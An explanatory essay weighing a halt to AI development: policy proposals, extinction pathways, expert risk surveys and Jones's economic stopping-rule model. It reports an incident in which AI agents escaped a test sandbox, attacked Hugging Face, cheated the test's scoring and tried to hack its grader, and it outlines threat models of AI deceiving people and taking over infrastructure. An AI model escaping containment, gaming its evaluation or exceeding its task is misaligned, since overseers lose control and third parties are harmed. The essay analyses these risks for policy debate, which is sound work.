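# Whether humanity should halt AI development if AI could become another means of destroying life on Earth

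## What halting AI development would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, programming or planning an experiment. A halt to AI development would stop companies and governments from building systems more capable than the ones they already have. Campaigners, some scientists and a few legislators want a halt because they fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill everyone, or help someone else do so. Opponents expect AI to cure diseases and make the world much richer, and they warn that if one country stopped, another that continued would take the lead. A bill on the issue reached the US Senate in September 2026, and that same month the head of a leading AI company asked his industry to slow down.

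### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing code, translating a contract and suggesting a chemistry experiment. A program that only plays chess doesn't qualify. The frontier moves quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the magazine Persuasion that engineers grow these systems from enormous amounts of data instead of coding them line by line. During training, the system makes a prediction (for a language model, typically the next word), and the training software adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. This process repeats a vast number of times. Engineers can then test what the system does well, but they mostly cannot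 tell how it works by inspecting it.

Engineers measure the computing power used to train an AI system by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. More operations generally produce a more capable system. Miotti notes that the data centres used for training draw as much electricity as small cities, so only a few organisations can afford the largest training runs. A legislator who wants to halt frontier AI can therefore ban training runs above a set number of operations and leave smaller ones legal.

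Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment failed during a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

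Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use nearly this definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but limit it to "economically relevant domains" and concede that there is no agreed definition. President Trump has ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. US government documents from late 2026 may therefore use the term for ordinary chatbots.

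One more term comes from decision theory. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. For AI, call the value of a good outcome 1 and the loss from a catastrophe C, and suppose that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate). Going ahead is then worth

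0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × C,

which is positive if C is below 9 and negative if C is above it. Two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about going ahead, because one thinks extinction five times as bad as success is good and the other thinks it a thousand times as bad. Halting has an expected value too, and it isn't zero: a halt delays or forgoes the benefits, while the other dangers to humanity carry on. The comparison is always between those two sums.

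### Who chooses, and among what

A halt is any stop to the development of more capable AI, whatever its length or conditions. A pause is a halt meant to end, either after a fixed time or once certain conditions are met. A prohibition has no end date and is either permanent or lifted only if a demanding condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so it is an alternative to a halt. The remaining option is to continue at whatever speed competition produces.

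What a halt would mean depends on who carries it out. A company can stop only its own training runs. A state can bind every company on its territory and put pressure on those abroad, for instance by refusing to export chips. A halt by humanity as a whole would in practice require an agreement among the states whose companies can build frontier systems. A policy that is sensible for all of them together may be a poor one for any of them alone, so a recommendation to "stop AI" is incomplete unless it specifies who should stop.

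A proposal to halt AI development must also specify which activity would stop. Most proposals target large training runs because these produce new capabilities. A halt could instead cover deployment, the release of finished systems to users, but this alone would not obviously have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came out of a test rather than a product in customers' hands. A draft bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress legislates safeguards. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, made a narrower request to governments during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he asked for a halt to "the most dangerous capabilities", above all recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next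 and better generation of AI. He wants work to continue on controllable tools that cure diseases and speed up science.

None of these proposals would halt all AI research. Translation apps and the software hospitals use to read scans, for example, would continue as before.

### Four proposals

Four texts set out the main options. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The third text, Amodei's essay, is the fullest case for pacing by someone who runs a frontier company. The fourth is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Act, drawing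 on the bill and its official section-by-section summary.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, letter of March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passing of time, with safety protocols meant to be ready |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement of October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No end date | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support |
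| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing; capabilities would grow more slowly | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Senate bill, its ban, per Stan | Building or deploying superintelligence | Permanently | Nothing short of repeal |
| Senate bill, its pause, per Stan | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | From enactment until the condition holds | A new federal department, fully staffed, with clear rules in place |

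"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, called for a pause of at least six months that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors. If companies did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high standard to meet in six months, and the letter did not specify what should happen if the protocols were unfinished by then. It also said that nobody should develop powerful AI without confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, which, taken literally, would extend the pause until that confidence existed.

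By 2025 the institute had dropped the fixed time limit. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The earlier proposal covered every model above a known benchmark, whereas this one covers a kind of system that does not exist yet. A company could train models far more powerful than GPT-4 without breaching the Statement, provided that it stopped short of superintelligence. It would be difficult to know where to stop, however, because the Statement gives no threshold. The Statement also names no one to judge whether the scientists agree or the public consents. These omissions are forgivable in a one-sentence declaration, but a treaty would have to address them.

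Amodei rejects a halt explicitly. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team from outside, which checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess the alignment of models and of the training process.
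2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

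Anthropic has committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what a company is doing but does not by itself slow development. The limits on speed are in the other two steps, which depend on competitors and governments.

Amodei also explains that he saw little use for a pause in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. Studying them for alignment, in his view, was like doing human psychology on bacteria. He now thinks the models are a "gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his own account, his old objection to a pause no longer applies. He still argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic could go on training and selling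 better models under pacing but not under a halt.

The Senate bill would prohibit any AI system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also impose a pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set its rules. An administration could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department unstaffed, or end it early with weak rules. Afterwards, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

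The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had trouble defining what their ban would cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they released on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, a ban on a future technology would arguably have covered a product that was already out. By 23 September, the sponsors had removed "match" and changed "a broad range" to "most domains".

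Even the later version may cover more systems than its sponsors suggest. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But Roll Call reports that Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Amodei treats significant deception as something current models can do but 2023 models could not, so a strict reading of that clause could cover frontier systems already in use. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. If the bill, which is still in committee, becomes law, much will depend on how the department applies the text.

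### What "destroying life on Earth" covers

"Destroying life on Earth" can refer to three different disasters. The end of all life would kill everything on the planet, including the microbes in the deep sea and the rock beneath it. Human extinction would kill every person, though insects, forests and most ocean life might survive. In a collapse of civilisation, people would survive but lose the states, industry and organised knowledge that keep billions of them alive, and they may or may not rebuild over the following centuries.

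The literature on AI is mostly about human extinction and collapse. Roussel and colleagues give "civilizational collapse or human extinction" as examples of a loss that could far exceed any strategic gain. Writers also worry about a permanent loss of control, in which people live on but can no longer change what the machines decide. The usual term for all the irreversible cases is "existential catastrophe," which means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The term excludes disasters from which humanity would recover, such as the Chernobyl-scale AI disaster Sanders has spoken of, or Amodei's scenario of rogue agents taking over the internet at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The distinction affects the calculation because C is much smaller for a recoverable disaster than for an existential catastrophe.

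Humanity already has nuclear weapons and is learning to engineer pathogens, so AI would be another means of destruction. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence declaration that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison is imperfect because a person has to launch a warhead, whereas a superintelligent system, Miotti argues, could pursue objectives of its own. AI could also make the older dangers worse by helping people design weapons, a capability the Senate bill specifically lists. Halting AI development would not reduce existing arsenals.

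Anyone deciding whether to halt AI development faces three questions. The first is whether the risk is worth taking, given the benefits AI might bring and the dangers humanity faces without it. The second is whether a halt would reduce the danger or only delay it. The third is what a company or state should do if others continue. Someone who thinks the risk is far too high, and that a halt observed by everyone would reduce it, may still be unsure about the third.

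## The danger AI would add to those that already exist

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how likely that is, and what dangers humanity faces without AI. People could lose control of a highly capable system, or someone could use AI to make a pathogen or another weapon. AI could also upset the balance that has so far deterred nuclear powers from attacking each other.

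### Loss of control

Barten and Meindertsma, who lead two groups that campaign on AI risk, set out the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction in a 2023 essay. A system may end up with a bad goal because its developers chose it badly, a malicious user supplied it, or training corrupted it. If the system were far more capable than people, it would probably achieve that goal. It could break into computers across the internet, mislead people with convincing stories, or earn money and pay people to act for it. Humanity could die out as a side effect, even if the system were not hostile, just as farmers have wiped out many species without meaning to.

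Most versions of the argument also rely on recursive self-improvement. If each system builds a better one, people might have little time to react. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although no system could improve itself recursively at the time. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. By September 2026, however, Amodei was writing that the process had begun across the industry and that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer.

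Programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at finding further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, self-improvement could slow down on its own.

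The best evidence on whether AI can be controlled is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which began when OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to cheat it. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

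The incident supports two steps of the argument. The agents pursued something their developers did not intend, and the barriers around them failed. It is much weaker evidence that AI could defeat people who were trying hard to stop it. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months, but this is a forecast.

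People could also lose control of AI without it escaping. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, says that people are handing more and more choices to AI, including whom to kill in wartime. Each decision to delegate may look sensible on its own, but together they may be hard to reverse.

An AI system that wrecked modern civilisation would not necessarily kill everyone, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues. People live all over the planet, some depend far less on infrastructure than others, and some could adapt after today's institutions had gone. An argument that AI could cause extinction therefore also has to explain how the survivors would die. An uncontrolled system that kept operating after the collapse could kill them, but a single accident probably could not. Permanent loss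 of control would still be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, even if humanity survived.

### Pathogens and the nuclear balance

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found the field of deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that AI will be able to "design very nasty viruses", biological and digital, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI has already helped scientists to design new viruses. Such help would be less useful to a terrorist without scientific training, who would also have to produce the virus, keep it viable and spread it, which takes materials and laboratory skill. The added danger depends largely on how much of that skill a model can replace.

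This route requires neither superintelligence nor misalignment. An obedient system would help a murderer unless its developers trained it to refuse. Making systems better at doing what users intend could even increase this risk.

AI could increase the risk of nuclear war by weakening deterrence. A nuclear power refrains from attacking another because the victim could strike back with weapons that survive the first attack, such as missiles on submarines. If AI made it possible to find those submarines, a first strike might look feasible, and a government that feared one might launch early in a crisis. AI in warning systems could also produce false alarms or leave leaders less time to check them. These risks are inferred, since AI has not played a decisive role in any publicly known nuclear crisis.

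Competition over AI might start a war. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier arguments that a race towards superintelligence raises the danger of great-power conflict as well as loss of control. A government that expected its rival to gain permanent supremacy would have a reason to attack first. In that case, AI would make existing arsenals more dangerous before anyone had built a superintelligence.

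### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that an invention changes the world only as fast as firms, hospitals and courts adopt it, that this takes decades, and that people correct failures along the way. They also argue that intelligence alone does not give power, which also depends on money, machines and institutions.

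A reader who replied to Barten and Meindertsma made a similar objection. The two campaigners had compared humanity to an amateur chess player who cannot foresee Magnus Carlsen's moves but can foresee losing to him. The reader answered that even a top chess program loses to an ordinary player if it starts without its queen. Carlsen's past games also prove his strength, while no war between humans and AI has taken place. Another reader replied that AI would start with advantages of its own, having absorbed most of the world's recorded information and being able to act much faster than people.

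The Hugging Face incident both weakens and supports the normal-technology view. It came out of a test, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. But it did little harm, and investigators could learn from it afterwards. Correcting mistakes works as long as the early ones are survivable, and Barten and Meindertsma deny that they would be with superintelligence.

Other sceptics doubt that present methods can reach superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the researchers, 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought present methods sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. On timing, 22.3% said that such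 AI already exists and a further 24.3% expected it within two years. Asked whether a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

If the sceptics are right that superintelligence will not be built, a ban on it would have little effect, good or bad. A pause on large training runs would be worse, because it would give up useful tools to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. Neither measure would remove the danger from pathogens.

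### What the estimates are worth

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports the project's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

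The next edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the survey's extinction figures. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 10%, double the 2023 median. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. With three versions of the question pooled, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

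Forecasting panels mix experts with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. In May and June 2026, panellists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated, for two scenarios, the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. An older tournament by the same institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

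| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | Not given | Forecasting Research Institute |
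| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% | Not given | Forecasting Research Institute |

The gap between 2% and 10% is the closest these forecasters come to estimating the benefit of slower AI. It doesn't measure the effect of a halt, because nobody asked them to assume that governments had deliberately stopped development, and a deliberate stop would have side effects.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord judged AI more likely to cause human extinction than climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined, as Barten and Meindertsma note. The 2026 panel agrees only in part, since its median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow.

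None of these figures is strong evidence, partly because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound almost alike, and Portfolio reports that those who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording can change a date that much, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate is not reliable either.

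The results also depend on who answers. Only about a tenth of the researchers replied in 2024, and those at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. The previous edition, which Grace (2024) presented in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, had a response rate of 15%, and a commenter on it objected that researchers who were not worried about AI might never have opened the invitation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests a different possible bias, towards people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

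Self-selected groups give far higher numbers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, though the organisers had changed the question slightly to ask about "unimpeded" development. In interviews filmed by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's odds to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

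A bigger problem is that extinction forecasters have no track record, because nobody will ever score a set of their forecasts the way weather forecasts are scored every day. Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while also saying that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Expert panels can disagree even about nearer and smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if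 it happens, comes by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance by 2031, even though the threshold for deaths is much lower. The two panels' estimates are compatible only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely.

Estimates can also draw on earlier published ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question, and warns that their answers probably echo published polls. Roussel and colleagues give racing states a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model. That figure is their own reading of several surveys they cite in support, none of which reports it.

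The evidence supports only a modest conclusion, that many people who know the technology well think the danger is real but cannot say how large it is. They also disagree about how fast AI should be developed. When researchers were asked in 2024 which pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster development, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. How to act without knowing the odds is a separate problem, but we can still ask what would follow if we knew them.

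### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from dangers that exist with or without AI, such as nuclear war. Even a small yearly risk accumulates. At 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for fifty years is 0.999^50, or about 95%. Transition risk is the one-time chance of existential catastrophe in moving from a world without superintelligence to one with it. Waiting longer exposes humanity to more background risk but may lower the transition risk.

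AI would add a danger of its own, and it would also change the older dangers. It could enlarge them, as with pathogens and the nuclear balance, or reduce them. Because it could reduce them, stopping AI would not plainly make humanity safer, as it would if AI only added a new danger.

AI offers the most hope against disease. Amodei expects AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and the same capabilities could produce a vaccine soon after an outbreak or detect a new pathogen before it spreads. Nuclear weapons are harder to deal with. AI might give leaders better warning systems or help inspectors check a treaty, but the warheads will exist for as long as governments choose to keep them. A superintelligence might impose peace on everyone, but whoever controlled it would hold more power than any government in history. Concentration of power was one of the two worries that the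 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised most often.

A worked example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that background risk is 0.1% a year, and that transition risk is 10% now but would fall to 5% after a wait of fifty years. Suppose also that success with AI removes the background risk. Building now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting gives

0.999^50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.904,

or about 90.4%. Waiting wins, but only just. If background risk is 0.2% a year, waiting falls to about 86% and building now is clearly better. The table adds cases in which AI does less than remove the background risk, or makes it worse. It compares the two choices at the end of the fifty years, when the world has superintelligence on either path.

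| Background risk per year | What successful AI does to it | Survival if built now | Survival if built after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Removes it | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| 0.2% | Removes it | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.2% | Halves it | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| 0.1% | Leaves it unchanged | 85.6% | 90.4% |
| 0.1% | Doubles it | 81.4% | 90.4% |

If AI leaves the background risk unchanged, waiting is safer at any yearly rate, because humanity runs the same background risk for fifty years on both paths and the wait halves the transition risk. The argument that humanity needs superintelligence soon to protect it from other dangers therefore holds only if those dangers are large and AI would remove most of them. With the transition risks above, and if AI eliminated the background risk entirely, building now and waiting would be equally safe at a background risk of about 0.108% a year. At 0.2% a year, AI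 would have to cut the background risk by more than half for building now to be safer.

Nobody knows the background rate, but the 2026 panel gives a rough indication. If AI progress is rapid, its median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. That leaves five points for other causes over about 74 years, or roughly 0.07% a year. Subtracting one median from another is crude, and a catastrophe here means the death of a tenth of humanity, far short of extinction. Even so, the result suggests that 0.1% a year may be too high for existential catastrophe, and a lower rate would favour waiting.

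The example depends on several assumptions, some of which favour waiting. One is that transition risk falls during the wait, which would require useful safety work. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, transition risk must fall to about 5.4% for the wait to break even. If it stayed at 10%, waiting would lower the chance of survival to about 86%. Another assumption is that everybody waits. If one country stopped for fifty years while another built superintelligence in the tenth year, humanity would still face the transition, and on the other country's terms.

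Other assumptions favour building now. One is that successful AI would remove the background risk at once, although even a very capable system might need decades to make the world safe. Another is that the background rate stays constant. A long halt might give governments time to reduce it by ordinary means such as disarmament, but they might equally let it grow.

Finally, the example covers only whether humanity survives. It leaves out the people who, during those fifty years, would die of diseases that AI might have cured, and the wealth that people would go without.

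## Economic growth against the chance of extinction

Weighing higher incomes against a chance of extinction requires expressing both in the same unit. Governments already put a monetary value on the risk of death when they decide how much a safety rule may cost. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, which implies spending up to $100,000 to spare someone a 1% chance of death.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version Jones, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI, asking how long society should use a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In a talk that Markus Academy (2023) summarised, he argued that AI differs fundamentally from nuclear technology because the existential risk comes with "incredible potential benefits". He doesn't claim to know the right answer, but his models show what it depends on.

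### The stopping rule

Suppose society can switch AI on for T years and then switch it off for good. While AI is on, consumption per person (the goods and services a person uses in a year) grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year also carries a risk δ of extinction, so the chance of surviving all T years is e^(−δT). To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

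Let u(c) be utility, the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero. A planner who decides for everyone then picks the T that maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT).

Population size and the planner's discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T.

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

−δe^(−δT)u(c) + e^(−δT)u′(c)gc = 0,

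where u′(c) is marginal utility, the well-being from one extra unit of consumption. The first term is the cost of another year, a chance δ of losing everything life offers. The second is the benefit, extra consumption of gc. Cancelling e^(−δT) and rearranging gives the stopping rule:

u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts well-being into money, and dividing by c converts the money into years of consumption. The planner keeps AI running while this value is below g/δ and stops AI when the value reaches g/δ.

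Growing richer raises the left side, provided that extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. A poor family might spend another 10% of income on heating, while a rich one might buy a fourth television. But if both families die, the rich one loses a more comfortable life. As AI makes people richer, they therefore gain less from another year of growth and lose more from the same risk of death, so eventually they should stop developing it.

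### The numbers

Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. He puts average American consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. He assumes growth of 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate. He tries extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year, figures he calls "completely made up".

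At an annual extinction risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly utility levels off. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With starting consumption set to 1, utility is 6 + ln c and u′(c)c is 1, so the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which is when people are e^4, or about 55, times richer. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), about 67%.

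When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however large c becomes. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This is again 6 at the start, but it reaches 10 when c is only 11/7, or about 1.57. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of survival. These results match Jones's table, which also covers γ = 3.

| γ | Extinction risk per year | AI runs for | Consumption at the end | Chance of survival |
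|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1% | 40 years | 55 times the start | 67% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 96% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 98% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | Never starts | No change | 100% |

The acceptable risk depends heavily on γ, the curvature of utility. A planner with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, while one with γ = 2 would accept about 4%. Economists often prefer values above 1, and the blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value at around 1.5. At that value, the planner would run AI for about 8 years, with a 92% chance of survival. But people reveal their γ through choices about ordinary sums of money, and nobody has observed them choosing between their present income and one 55 times as large.

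The planner also has to know the risk very precisely. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts. The threshold is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.67% a year. A planner with logarithmic utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the annual risk were 1%, but refuse to start if it were above 1.67%, and no one can estimate the risk that finely. Someone who thought 1% and 2% equally likely would stop after about seven and a half years, which is not the best choice if the risk is 1% or if it is 2%.

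Even the refusal at 2% is sensitive to the assumed value of a year of life. In a later paper, Jones pairs the same $10 million with consumption of $56,000 per person, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. At that value, a planner with logarithmic utility would run AI for five years at a 2% yearly risk and accept a nearly 10% chance of extinction. At a 1% yearly risk, the planner would run AI for 55 years, with a 42% chance of extinction.

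People with different incomes should also disagree about whether to take the risk. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and that person would start using AI even at a 2% yearly risk. To someone who consumes twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, and that person would not start even at 1%. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that poorer countries may be readier to take the gamble. He also warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI, and who would expose everyone to the risk of extinction, may tolerate more risk than the average person.

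### Longer lives

In Jones's second, more realistic model, consumption grows at 2% a year without AI, and the planner chooses once whether to adopt it. Adopting AI raises growth to 10% but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. AI may also reduce ordinary mortality from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones calculates the largest one-time risk worth accepting.

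For γ = 2 the arithmetic is short. A yearly benefit of 1 that lasts for ever, discounted at a rate r, is worth 1/r today. Jones's figures make r 2% without AI, half of it from mortality and half from impatience net of births. The ceiling on utility is 7, so life without AI is worth

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

The shortfall of 25 from the ceiling narrows as people grow richer. With 10% growth, it falls to 1/0.12, or about 8, and the total rises to about 342. The planner should then adopt AI if the risk is below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Immediate infinite consumption would remove the remaining shortfall of 8 and raise the limit only to 7.1%.

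If mortality halves, r falls to 1.5% and the ceiling term grows from 350 to 7/0.015, or 467. The total becomes 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Faster growth can only bring people closer to a ceiling that Americans are already near, while longer lives give them more years near it. Jones describes mortality and extinction as "in the same units", since both are chances of dying.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
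|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

The median estimate of 10% from the 2024 survey of AI researchers lies between 4.9% and 29%. If that estimate is right and γ is 2, AI is worth the risk if it halves mortality, but not if it only makes people richer.

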